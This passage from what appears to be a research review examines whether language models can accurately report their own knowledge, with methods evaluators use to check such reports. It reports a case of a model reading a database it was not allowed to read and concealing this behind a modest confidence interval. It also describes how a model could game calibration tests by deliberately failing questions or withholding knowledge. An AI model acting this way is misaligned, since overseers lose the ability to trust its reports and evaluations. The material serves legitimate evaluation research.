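Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by beginning to work out its answer to the prompt and then identifying the property from that answer. This would explain why the models could not predict the length of their responses, the name of the main character in their story, or whether their film review would be positive. A model probably can't work out a whole story internally before it starts its prediction. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

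A model that simulates its answer to a factual question learns what it would say, but not whether the answer is true, because that depends on the world. Binder and colleagues note this difference and suggest that a model could use the probability it gives to the simulated answer to estimate whether it is true. This would be a form of privileged access to its own uncertainty, but their experiments did not test it.

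### Comparing a model with its near-twin

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. If Llama predicts its own behavior better than GPT-4o does, one explanation is that Llama has privileged access to itself. Another is that GPT-4o learned from different text and has different habits, which make its predictions of Llama less accurate. A near-twin of Llama, trained on the same examples, would have been a much stricter comparison.

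Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made this kind of comparison with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that their training started from. The researchers needed a truth about each model that did not depend on its answers, and used the probabilities it gives to strings of text. For a pair of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", a model's direct preference is

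Δ<sub>direct</sub> = log *P*(*S*<sub>1</sub>) − log *P*(*S*<sub>2</sub>),

where *P*(*S*<sub>1</sub>) and *P*(*S*<sub>2</sub>) are the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Then they asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other.

The researchers calculated the correlation between model A's answers and model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. If A has privileged access to its own preferences, its answers should fit them better than they fit the preferences of a very similar model.

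On 294 sentence pairs that the models did not all judge alike, a model's answers about which sentence was grammatical fit the preferences of its near-twins, and of other models from the same family, about as well as its own. The fit was 0.03 lower for unrelated models. After adjusting for how similar two models' preferences were, pairing a model with itself gave a slightly worse fit than expected. No correlation was above 0.25, although the models' answers and preferences both usually favored the grammatical sentence. The result was the same when models chose which of two words should continue a text, including random strings of words, where no continuation is correct and so models can't agree just by being right.

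This is the best control for similarity in any of these studies, but the questions are not ideal for finding privileged access. A model doesn't need to consult its own probabilities to say which sentence is better English, even if it has access to them. Song and colleagues neither asked the models to predict those probabilities nor trained them to. They also acknowledge that larger, closed models might give a different result. The study is good evidence that a model's judgments about language are a poor guide to its own probabilities, but weaker evidence about what a model could report if asked about those probabilities directly.

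### Questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong

A model's hidden states might contain privileged information even if none of its reports use it. Ashuach and colleagues looked for such information in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Alibaba, Meta and Google. They trained probes on each model's hidden states at the end of a question, before any answer, to predict whether that model would answer correctly. For the outsider comparison, they trained probes to predict the same model's results from another model's hidden states on the same question.

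On the full tests, the outsider did about as well for most models. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. So a sign in Gemma's hidden states that Gemma will succeed is usually also a sign that Llama will. The outsider's success might mean that models have no privileged information about their own correctness, or only that each model's information is a good substitute for the other's.

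Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. The advantage was small, about 5% of the gap between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect score. When they added a 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC on two of the three sets and less consistent on the third. On mathematical questions there was no advantage, and on one of the two sets the outsiders mostly did better.

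The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense, because an equation's difficulty depends mostly on the equation, while whether a model can recall who founded a town depends on what that model learned in training. The advantage on factual questions was also absent from the earliest hidden states and grew during the computation, as expected if it comes from retrieving a memory.

Choosing only these questions also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. Whenever Gemma gets one of them right, Llama gets it wrong, so a probe that learned to treat signs of Gemma's success as signs of Llama's will make mistakes. These mistakes can happen only if some of the signal is specific to one model, so the result is still evidence of privileged information. But its size is not a good estimate of the advantage on ordinary questions. Even if a probe can find this information, the models might not use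 it when they say what they know.

### Asking about AI models in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the most thorough test of statements that models make in words. They asked each model to predict its own behavior on nine evaluations, which cover subjects such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, exploiting flaws in a task, and giving correct answers. The study's 12 model entries are six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these three tested with and without reasoning.

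Each evaluation has many conditions, and the model has a measured rate in each. In the test of caving to pushback, for example, a condition is one subject from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model predicts its rate in each condition, and the score is the correlation *r* between the predicted and measured rates. A model scores well if it correctly predicts where it will cave most often, even if all its predicted rates are too low.

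When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost worthless (*r* = 0.04). Showing a model its own measured results in other conditions raised *r* to 0.19, and showing it the exact questions raised *r* to 0.24. The table compares the 0.24 with the figures for three outsiders, on all nine evaluations and on the one that measures how often the model answers correctly.

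| Source of the prediction | Average of nine evaluations | Capability evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The same model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models, each asked about itself, averaged | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results, averaged | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The second row is the generic-subject control, in which the model gets the same questions but predicts how "capable AI agents in general" would behave. This worked about as well as asking the model about itself (the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error).

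The generic-subject control is not enough on its own. A model asked how AI agents in general would do might use itself as the example, just as a person asked whether most people know the capital of Mongolia might first check whether they know it. The model's generic answer would then contain privileged information, so it would score the same as its answer about itself. An evaluator needs other models' answers to rule this out.

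Those answers did better still, at 0.35, though some of that lead probably comes from averaging, which partly cancels out individual models' mistakes. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this problem in another comparison by scoring each model's answers about itself against every model's behavior. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behavior of the others. It would be hard to tell from the answers alone which model each set was about.

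They also tested whether models make better use of their own record. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, saw a model's measured results in some conditions and predicted the rest. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.28. The model's own predictions from the same record correlated at 0.19. Models also predicted no better from their own record than from another model's.

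One result leaves some room for self-knowledge. After the researchers removed what other models' measured behavior could predict, the models' predictions about themselves still had a correlation of 0.12 with their behavior (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from the tests of bias and caving to pushback. It might reflect privileged access, but it could also arise if a model noticed something about the questions that the average of this group of models missed.

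The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. Where a high rate is harmful, models gave themselves lower rates than they gave AI agents in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.15 when they had only a description and 0.09 when they had the exact questions. On the capability evaluation, they gave themselves higher scores. Similarly, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own.

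The frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting themselves, although the margin of error is wide enough to hide a small improvement. Where reasoning helped models predict themselves, it helped them predict other models about as much.

Training a model on records of its own behavior improved only the kind of prediction included in the training. It also changed the behavior, so the model's predictions partly described how it behaved before the training. This seems to conflict with Binder and colleagues, who found that a retrained GPT-4o's predictions partly matched its changed behavior. Blandfort and Pawar attribute the conflict to a difference in tasks. A model can compute its answer to a single prompt while it reads that prompt, but nothing it computes then represents how often it would give in across hundreds of conversations about law. If they're right,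 it is much better to ask a model "Can you answer this question?" than "How much do you know about law?"

### Why the capability result settles little

The capability evaluation is the closest of the nine to knowledge reports. Models predicted their own results about as well when the question was about themselves (0.43) as when it was about AI agents in general (0.40). The models hardly differed in which subjects were hard for them, so the evaluation can't show that the 0.43 comes only from general knowledge about AI models.

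Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation in a model's results is specific to that model with the formula

specific share = 1 − (*r*<sub>pool</sub> / *c*)²,

where *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's results and the average results of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that anyone could reach given the noise in the measurements. For the capability evaluation, the share is about 0.04. Since *r*<sub>pool</sub> is 0.83, *c* must be roughly 0.85 (only roughly, because these are averages over several models).

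The predictions of a model that knew all its own strengths and weaknesses would reach 0.85, while those of a model that knew nothing about itself but knew perfectly what AI models in general find hard would reach 0.83. An evaluator could easily miss a difference that small, so the test can hardly distinguish these two models, let alone two whose knowledge is partial. The real models' 0.43 is evidence against their knowing their own strengths clearly, since that alone would have put them near 0.85. But it doesn't show whether the accuracy they do have comes from information about themselves.

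The null result is more informative where models differ more. On the tests of whether an agent breaks the policies it is supposed to follow, about 97% of the variation was specific to the model. On one of these tests, models' self-reports predicted their own behavior at 0.11, while other models' self-reports predicted it at 0.24. The models did not seem to know what was specific to their own behavior, even though much of it was. But they saw only the opening of each task, and it is hard for anyone to forecast a long interaction from that. Blandfort and Pawar use the model-specific shares only to rank the evaluations, because the estimates depend on which models are in the group.

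Averages over whole subjects also hide differences between models, since two models might both answer 80% of law questions correctly but miss different ones. In the study by Ashuach and colleagues, one model was right and the other wrong on about a fifth of the factual questions, so single facts leave much more room for privileged access than whole subjects do. The modest signs of privileged access in their work and in that of Kadavath and colleagues both come from single facts. A fairer test would put the same factual questions to several models, ask each which ones it can answer, and score every model's reports against every model's results on the questions where the models' results differ. Testing planted knowledge with random content, like the preference weights in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, would also work, because an outsider has no way to guess it.

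### Concept injection

All these tests depend on finding an outsider who is a fair match for the model. Concept injection avoids this by changing something inside the model that nobody could see from the text. The researcher finds a direction in the hidden states that is associated with a concept, such as dogs, and tells the model that someone may insert a thought into its mind. While the model reads a line such as "Trial 1: What do you detect?", the researcher adds the direction to its hidden states on some trials but not others. The model then says whether it detects a thought and what the thought is about.

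Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models can sometimes notice and name an injected concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but he stresses that the ability is "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

A model might pass this test by noticing only that something is odd. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the hidden states unchanged and instead used a strange prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B detected real injections with few false alarms, but it also reported injections when only the prompt was strange. When asked to choose between "injection", "manipulated prompt" and "neither", it did little better than chance. Google's Gemma 3 27B mostly chose "neither". Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models because only Anthropic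 can change Claude's hidden states.

They also apply the outsider control to experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that used only the input did about as well as the models. They argue that even real privileged access would not be introspection in the strong sense, which requires one process to monitor another. An evaluator of knowledge reports does not need introspection in that sense, since information that outsiders lack is useful whatever process supplies it.

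A model can also fail to report something it has detected. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections in its answers, although its hidden states contained clear signs that it had detected them, which faded in the last steps of the computation. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection in AI might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

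In December 2026, Shiller reviewed a year of this research and repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. The strongest candidates for introspection are commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect, so he thinks it is now up to the companies to show that their models are different.

However, a model could be good at detecting injected concepts and still be bad at reporting its knowledge. An injected concept is a temporary change that the experimenter makes to the hidden states, whereas a fact is stored in the model's parameters and affects the hidden states only when something in the text triggers it.

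### When the source of the accuracy matters

If a model's self-reports are accurate, it often doesn't matter to the user whether they are about that model or about AI models in general. If a chatbot reports 80% confidence in its answers to a lawyer's questions and is right 80% of the time, the lawyer gains little from learning whether the number is based on the chatbot's own memory or on which legal questions are generally hard for AI.

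Whether a report is about this model or about AI models in general matters when the model differs from those it has read about. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a chatbot on its own contracts. Most chatbots don't know a private firm's contracts, so a model that relies on what it knows about chatbots in general will wrongly say that it doesn't know them. Slocum and colleagues may have seen this happen when models trained on documents about recent events still sometimes declined to answer on the grounds that the events were too recent. If a developer uses unlearning to remove a topic from a model, the model might make the opposite mistake and still claim to know the topic, because most models know it.

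The distinction also matters to someone choosing between models. If every model's report describes a typical model, a user can't tell from the reports which model to ask. The strong and weak Claude models in Variengien's experiment gave similar estimates of their own ability, so a user relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the stronger one. For the same reason, agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it seems. If three chatbots report that a topic is beyond them, but all are repeating claims about chatbots from their training data, the second and third reports add nothing to the first.

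Finally, if a report contains only general knowledge about AI models, evaluators may have a better source for it. On the capability evaluation, other models' measured results predicted a model's strengths far better than its own report did, and evaluators can use those results without questioning the model.

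## Checking a single report

Other models' results may predict how well a chatbot handles law questions in general, but a lawyer can't use them or a good calibration record to determine whether the chatbot knows a particular document. If the chatbot's report about that document matters, the lawyer needs a case check, which is a test designed to confirm or refute one particular report.

The evaluator completes four steps before giving the model any questions. They restate the report as a prediction and list the rival explanations for what the model might do. They then choose a test on which those explanations predict different results, and work out how much each result should change their mind.

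### Thirteen right answers out of twenty

Suppose a chatbot says it doesn't know a particular settlement agreement. The evaluator can treat this report as a prediction that the chatbot will do no better on questions about the text than a model that has never seen it. To test this, the evaluator writes 20 four-option questions about the agreement's details. If the report is true and the options are equally plausible, the chatbot should get about 25% right. If the report is false, the evaluator expects about 70%, because even a model that has learned a document won't recall all of it.

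The chatbot gets 13 right. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this result if the chatbot knows the document, divided by its probability if the chatbot is guessing. Each right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.70/0.25 = 2.8 and each wrong answer by 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, so

likelihood ratio = 2.8<sup>13</sup> × 0.4<sup>7</sup> ≈ 1,065.

The result is about 1,000 times as probable if the chatbot knows the document as if it doesn't. To update on the result, the evaluator multiplies the earlier odds that the chatbot knows the document by this ratio. An evaluator who thought the odds were nine to one that the report was true should now think they are about 118 to one that it is false. One who started at 999 to one that it was true, perhaps because the only copy was in a locked filing cabinet, should now be at about even odds and should check who had access to the cabinet.

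The 70% is a guess, and the ratio depends on it. The ratio would be about 480 with 50%, but only 13 with 90%, because a model that knew the document that well would rarely miss seven questions. An evaluator who chose the percentage after seeing the score could pick one that gave the ratio they wanted.

### When the options can be guessed

The 25% figure is a bigger weakness, because a model that has read many similar agreements may exceed it without having seen this one. The table shows how the ratio changes as guessing gets easier.

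| Accuracy without having seen the document | Likelihood ratio for 13 right out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 1,065 |
| 34% | 48 |
| 50% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.0 |

If a model that didn't know the document would get 60% right, the chatbot's 13 right answers are no evidence that it knew the document. They could even be evidence that it didn't, because the easy options would also help a model that knew the document. If such a model would get 85% right, a score of 13 favors the chatbot's denial by about 10 to 1.

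The evaluator can fix this by measuring the guessing rate with a control model that never saw the document. If the control gets 12 of the 20 right, the evaluator has learned only that the questions were easy. If it gets 5, the original calculation looks reasonable, but 20 questions give only a rough estimate of the rate. A model whose true rate was 49% could still get only 5 right, and the ratio would then be only 2.5. It's better to use several control models and drop the questions they answer easily before testing the model. The controls should also be about as capable as the tested model, since a weaker one may score badly just because it is worse at guessing.

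*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a test of this kind to find out which books a model was trained on. Each question shows a real passage and three paraphrases, and the model has to pick the real one. Models often favor options in certain positions, so the researchers used all 24 orders of the four options. ChatGPT picked the real passage 72% of the time on average for older books that it had probably seen. For comparison, the researchers used books published from 2023 onward, which the tested models couldn't have read.

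If a model does better on old books than on new ones, the old passages may simply be easier to identify. Ten people who took a portion of the test averaged 34% and did slightly better on the new books, which is evidence against this explanation. But people are a poor substitute for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Duarte and colleagues also acknowledge that bestsellers are widely quoted online, so a model might recognize a passage without having trained on the book.

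Later researchers chose closer comparisons. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) pairs books by the same author, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1, and his *The Secret of Secrets*, which came out after the cutoff. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how much of a book a model could continue word for word. From a 2025 novel that couldn't have been in their training data, the Llama models reproduced only the copyright notice, which is much the same in every book.

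The closest control so far is a near-copy of the tested model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the last part of the main training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer publishes its training data. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. The control was the developer's own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from these insertions. They then measured how much more probable each document's text had become.

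Training on some documents also made similar ones more probable, even when neither model had seen them. For research papers, this spillover was larger than the extra effect of training on the paper itself. Even with a near-perfect control model, the evaluator therefore needs unseen documents of the same kind for comparison. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen research papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

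### Asking again in other words

The easiest way for an evaluator to get more evidence is to repeat the request for the report. If the answer keeps changing, a single report deserves little weight. A stable answer rules out chance as an explanation, but little else. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of their own behavior were very stable (0.8 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect), although those descriptions fit other models about as well as they fit the models that wrote them.

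A model's claim to know something can also be stable because it reflects how famous the subject is. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), models chose which of two names they recognized better. Their choices correlated at about 0.6 with how widely known a name was among all the models tested, but hardly at all with each model's own record on the names it demonstrably knew. That record excludes names the model didn't know, so it varied less and any relationship would be harder to detect. The models almost never chose an invented name over one they really knew, which suggests that such claims are reliable for identifying invented names but a poor measure of how much a model knows about a real person.

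Repeating the factual questions is more useful, especially in reverse. Calderon and colleagues found that reversing a question exposes failures of recall that rephrasing does not. For the settlement agreement, an evaluator might ask how long the notice period is, and later ask which obligation has a 45-day limit.

Reworded questions about the same clause aren't independent evidence, though. If the evaluator asked each of the 20 questions three times, got the same answers and counted 60 results, the ratio would rise from about 1,000 to more than a billion without any new information. The 24 orders in the test by Duarte and colleagues have the same limitation, because they give hundreds of answers per book from only about 30 passages.

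### Records from outside the model

Researchers can use training data and logs to answer some questions that they can't answer by asking the model. If the training data is public, they can use an index to count how often any string of words occurs in it. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses such counts for two families of open models, and tests whether the family whose training data contains a sentence more often also predicts that sentence better. Because both families are compared on the same sentence, differences between seen and unseen sentences can't distort the result.

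A model doesn't necessarily know a document that was in its training data. The document's absence is stronger evidence that the model doesn't know it, but isn't proof, since the model could have learned the contents from a summary. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that after researchers removed passages from the training data and trained a model again, it could even complete some of them word for word.

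Records of what a model read during a task are easier to interpret. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a 2026 case in which an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, came across the exact answer to a numerical problem in a database it wasn't supposed to read. The model didn't disclose this, and gave a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight". An evaluator looking only at the answer would have seen a sensible amount of uncertainty. The database access shows that the model had the answer, but not why it reported uncertainty, since it might have doubted that the figure was right.

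### Signals inside the model

Anthropic's evidence about the reason came from the model's hidden states, which a tool had translated into text. The text described an attempt to keep "plausible deniability". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a tool. One copy of the model learns to describe a hidden state in words, a second learns to rebuild the hidden state from the description, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. The descriptions sometimes include details that were never in the conversation, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm them by other methods. In the database case, the description agrees with the record, which makes it much more believable than it would be on its own.

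In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signs that a model recognizes a name. They asked small models from Google and Meta for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the "unknown" directions responded to the name "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men".

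These directions also affect what the model does. Strengthening the "unknown" direction in Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model made it refuse almost every question about unknown names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

The signal had much less influence on whether the model claimed to know something than on whether it answered. When asked "Are you sure you know" a particular player or film, the model leaned toward yes even for names it didn't know, and strengthening the "known" direction increased this only slightly. An evaluator who finds the signal has evidence about what the model knows, but can't assume that the model's report is based on the signal.

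Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that lucky guesses and failures of recall may have put some names in the wrong group. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) checks names against the training data instead, and finds that hidden states strongly predict whether a name occurred there.

A recognition signal can also respond to a familiar name when the model lacks the knowledge in question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Internal features associated with known names and answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. It had apparently recognized Karpathy's name without knowing his papers. The signal would be fair evidence that the model knows who he is, but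 poor evidence that it knows what he wrote.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared a model's account of how it solved a problem with the computation it actually used. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95. The researchers traced two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum at about 92 and one that worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as schools teach. It probably learned to describe this method from people's explanations, while learning to add in its own way.

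The addition example concerns a method rather than knowledge, but it shows that a correct answer doesn't establish that the model's account of where the answer came from is accurate. The criterion in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) is whether the same internal structure produced both the self-report and the decision it describes. For a knowledge report, an evaluator would look for signals that affect both whether the model can answer and whether it says it can.

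Evidence from a model's hidden states needs controls as strict as those for multiple-choice questions. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested probes on answers that models had written themselves, and found that ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. Without that comparison, an evaluator could have mistaken information available in the text for a signal found only in the hidden states.

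### Why a denial is harder to confirm

A model can prove that it knows the settlement agreement by giving details it couldn't have guessed, but it has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't know the agreement.

Suppose the chatbot gets only 5 of the 20 questions right. This score is about 5,400 times as probable for a guesser as for a model that would get 70% right, so it strongly supports the denial over the possibility that the chatbot knows most of the document. It is much weaker evidence against partial knowledge. A model that had learned a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would get about 40% right on average, and a score of 5 is only 2.7 times as probable for a pure guesser as for this model. The test also can't distinguish ignorance from withheld knowledge, which a model has but doesn't show when asked. A model that deliberately picked its answers at random would also average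 25%.

Asking the question more times doesn't solve the problem. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from small open models, and on 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. Most evaluators would accept a model's denial that it knows the answer after far fewer wrong answers. Yet on 9% of all the questions, the researchers' probe ranked the right answer first, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

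Comparing a model with its near-twin doesn't reliably show whether it trained on a document either. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, Banaei and colleagues' main measure detected only 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on once, and a more refined measure detected 8.8%. The researchers could detect most documents once the model had seen them between four and eight times. They stress that their tests' failures don't show that the training left no evidence.

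When a model denies knowing something, a wrong answer supports the denial only to the extent that the model would have answered correctly if it had known. An evaluator can strengthen the test by letting the model reason first, asking about the fact in both directions, and offering answers to choose from. The best support for a denial usually comes from a record, such as one showing that the document in question dates from after the model's release and that the model had no way to look it up.

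### Sixty checks without an error

An evaluator may run case checks on many reports and find no false ones. If a share *p* of the reports is false and each check would expose a false one, the chance of finding none in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 60 checks,

(1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049.

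A shortcut for estimating the bound is to divide 3 by the number of checks, which gives 5% for 60 checks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a particular complication. Similarly, finding no false reports in 60 checks is compatible with one report in 21 being false. If one of the 60 checks had found a false report, the bound would be 7.7%.

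The bound covers only reports drawn in the same way as the ones checked. If the evaluator picked 60 reports at random from a chatbot's answers about contracts, the bound applies to that chatbot's other answers about contracts. Extending it to medical questions requires a separate argument.

The checks must also be independent. The 60 reports might concern 12 documents, with five reports on each. If a model that is wrong in one report on a document tends to be wrong in all five, the evaluator effectively has closer to 12 checks, and the bound becomes 22%.

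A weak check also raises the bound. If it detects only half of the false reports, the 5% becomes almost 10%. Suppose a model falsely denied having trained on each of 60 documents, and the evaluator's test caught 3.8% of such denials. The test would have about a 10% chance of catching none of them. Sixty clean checks of "I don't know" may therefore be much weaker evidence than sixty clean checks of "I know".

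Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that when no errors are found, an estimate should also use prior knowledge. Suppose reports from similar models have been false about one time in five, and the evaluator gives that history the weight of ten checks. A standard calculation then gives an upper bound of about 6.7%. Choosing a weight of ten is a judgment, and so is leaving out the history, since that treats it as irrelevant.

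None of these figures can be calculated from a collection of striking cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes and a biased sample. The addition example shows that a model's account of its method can be wrong, but not how often it is. Anthropic emphasized that cover-ups like the one with the database were extremely rare.

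Even a model that knows nothing will get a high score if the evaluator runs enough tests. A model that guesses has about a 1.4% chance of getting at least 10 of 20 four-option questions right. If the evaluator gives it such a test on each of 60 documents it has never seen, there is a 57% chance that at least one score will be that high. Anyone who publishes that score should publish the other 59 with it.

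## How the tested model can shape the evidence

The tested model can distort the evidence because it produces both the report and most of the data that evaluators use to check the report. It can leave questions unanswered, make its own forecasts come true, or write and grade the test. Its developer may also have trained it on the kind of report that the evaluator wants to check.

A model can shape the evidence in these ways without having anything like a motive. If fine-tuning has made a model cautious, it will skip hard questions just as a model trying to look good would. Some remedies work in both cases, but others work only if the model is doing its best.

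### Answering only some of the questions

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 questions. The model says "I know" to 500 of them and answers 450 of those correctly. It says "I don't know" to the other 500 and gives no answer, although it would have answered 300 of them correctly if required to. An evaluator who scores only the claims to know will find that 90% of them are true. But 60% of the denials were false, so only 650 of the 1,000 reports were true (450 claims and 200 denials).

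Some of the 300 correct answers could be lucky guesses. If the questions had four options, and the model knew a share *k* of the 500 answers and guessed the rest at random, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.6, which makes *k* about 0.47. The model would then have known about 233 of the answers it said it didn't know. With open questions, lucky guesses are rarer, so most of the 300 would reflect knowledge.

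Scoring only the claims also rewards a model for claiming less. Each of the three imaginary models in this table would get 750 of the 1,000 questions right. They differ only in how sure they have to be before they say "I know".

| Says "I know" to | Right among those | Right among the rest, if made to answer | Accuracy of the claims | Reports that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99 | 651 of 900 | 99% | 35% |
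| 500 | 450 | 300 of 500 | 90% | 65% |
| 900 | 720 | 30 of 100 | 80% | 79% |

The model whose claims to know are most accurate has the fewest true reports overall. Someone who acts only on "I know" might still prefer it, but the 99% accuracy of those claims doesn't show that nearly three quarters of its denials are false.

The evaluator can fix this by picking the questions and requiring an answer to every one, as Qian and colleagues did by making models choose a value even when they said they were guessing. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can require answers to a random sample of the denials. If the sample is 60 of the 500 denials and the model answers 36 correctly, the 95% interval for the share of false denials is roughly 48% to 72%. That interval is wide, but it is enough to show that the denials are unreliable.

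Some models will refuse anyway. Suppose the model declines 50 of the 500 questions and gets 270 of the other 450 right. Dropping the refusals gives a false-denial rate of 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 54%, if the model knew none of the 50 answers, to 64%, if it knew all of them. The evaluator should publish that range. The evaluator should treat answers in the wrong format the same way, since a model may be most likely to break the format on the questions it finds hardest.

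The model shouldn't choose the questions either. Khaitan and colleagues let a model pick the conjectures it would attempt, so its record can't show how it would do on someone else's list. Asking a chatbot to name the parts of a contract it doesn't know creates a similar problem, because it can name only the parts it has some idea of. It's better to draw clauses at random and ask about each one.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

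Even if the model answers every question, its answers may not be the best it can give. Suppose it gets 70% of questions right when it tries. If it honestly states 70% confidence each time, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it instead states 0% each time and deliberately answers every question wrong, it gets a perfect Brier score of 0.

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the model's chance of being right stays the same whatever confidence it states. Here the model controls both its chance of being right and its stated confidence, so the proof does not apply. The table shows the effect on the usual scores over 100 questions.

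| What the model does | Right answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States 70% and tries, on all 100 | 70 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| States 70% and tries on 50, states 0% and answers wrongly on 50 | 35 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| States 0% and answers wrongly, on all 100 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

A model that deliberately fails half the questions appears to know itself much better than one that tries on all of them. (The last AUROC is undefined because there are no right answers to pair with the wrong ones.)

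Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the general problem of scoring predictions that influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces the probability *p*, the actual probability of a run becomes

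*f*(*p*) = *p* − (3/2)(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

They call a prediction *p* honest if it equals the probability the forecaster assigns after announcing it, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*. This example has three such fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Announcing 10% or 90% gives an expected Brier score of 0.09, and announcing 60% gives 0.24 (lower is better). But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the actual probability rises to 94.6% and the expected score is 0.054, better than for any honest prediction. An AI that optimizes its expected score would therefore overstate the risk of a run and make one very likely.

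The same problem arises beyond the bank example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under the Brier score, or any other rule that normally rewards only honest predictions, a dishonest prediction can score better than the only honest one. This can happen even when changing the prediction always moves the actual probability by a smaller amount. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring prediction is almost never honest. In their simulations, it was often off by more than 5–10%.

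They also derive a limit on how far off it can be. The distance between the best-scoring prediction *p* and the actual probabilities *f*(*p*) is at most

*L<sub>f</sub>* × *L<sub>G</sub>* / γ,

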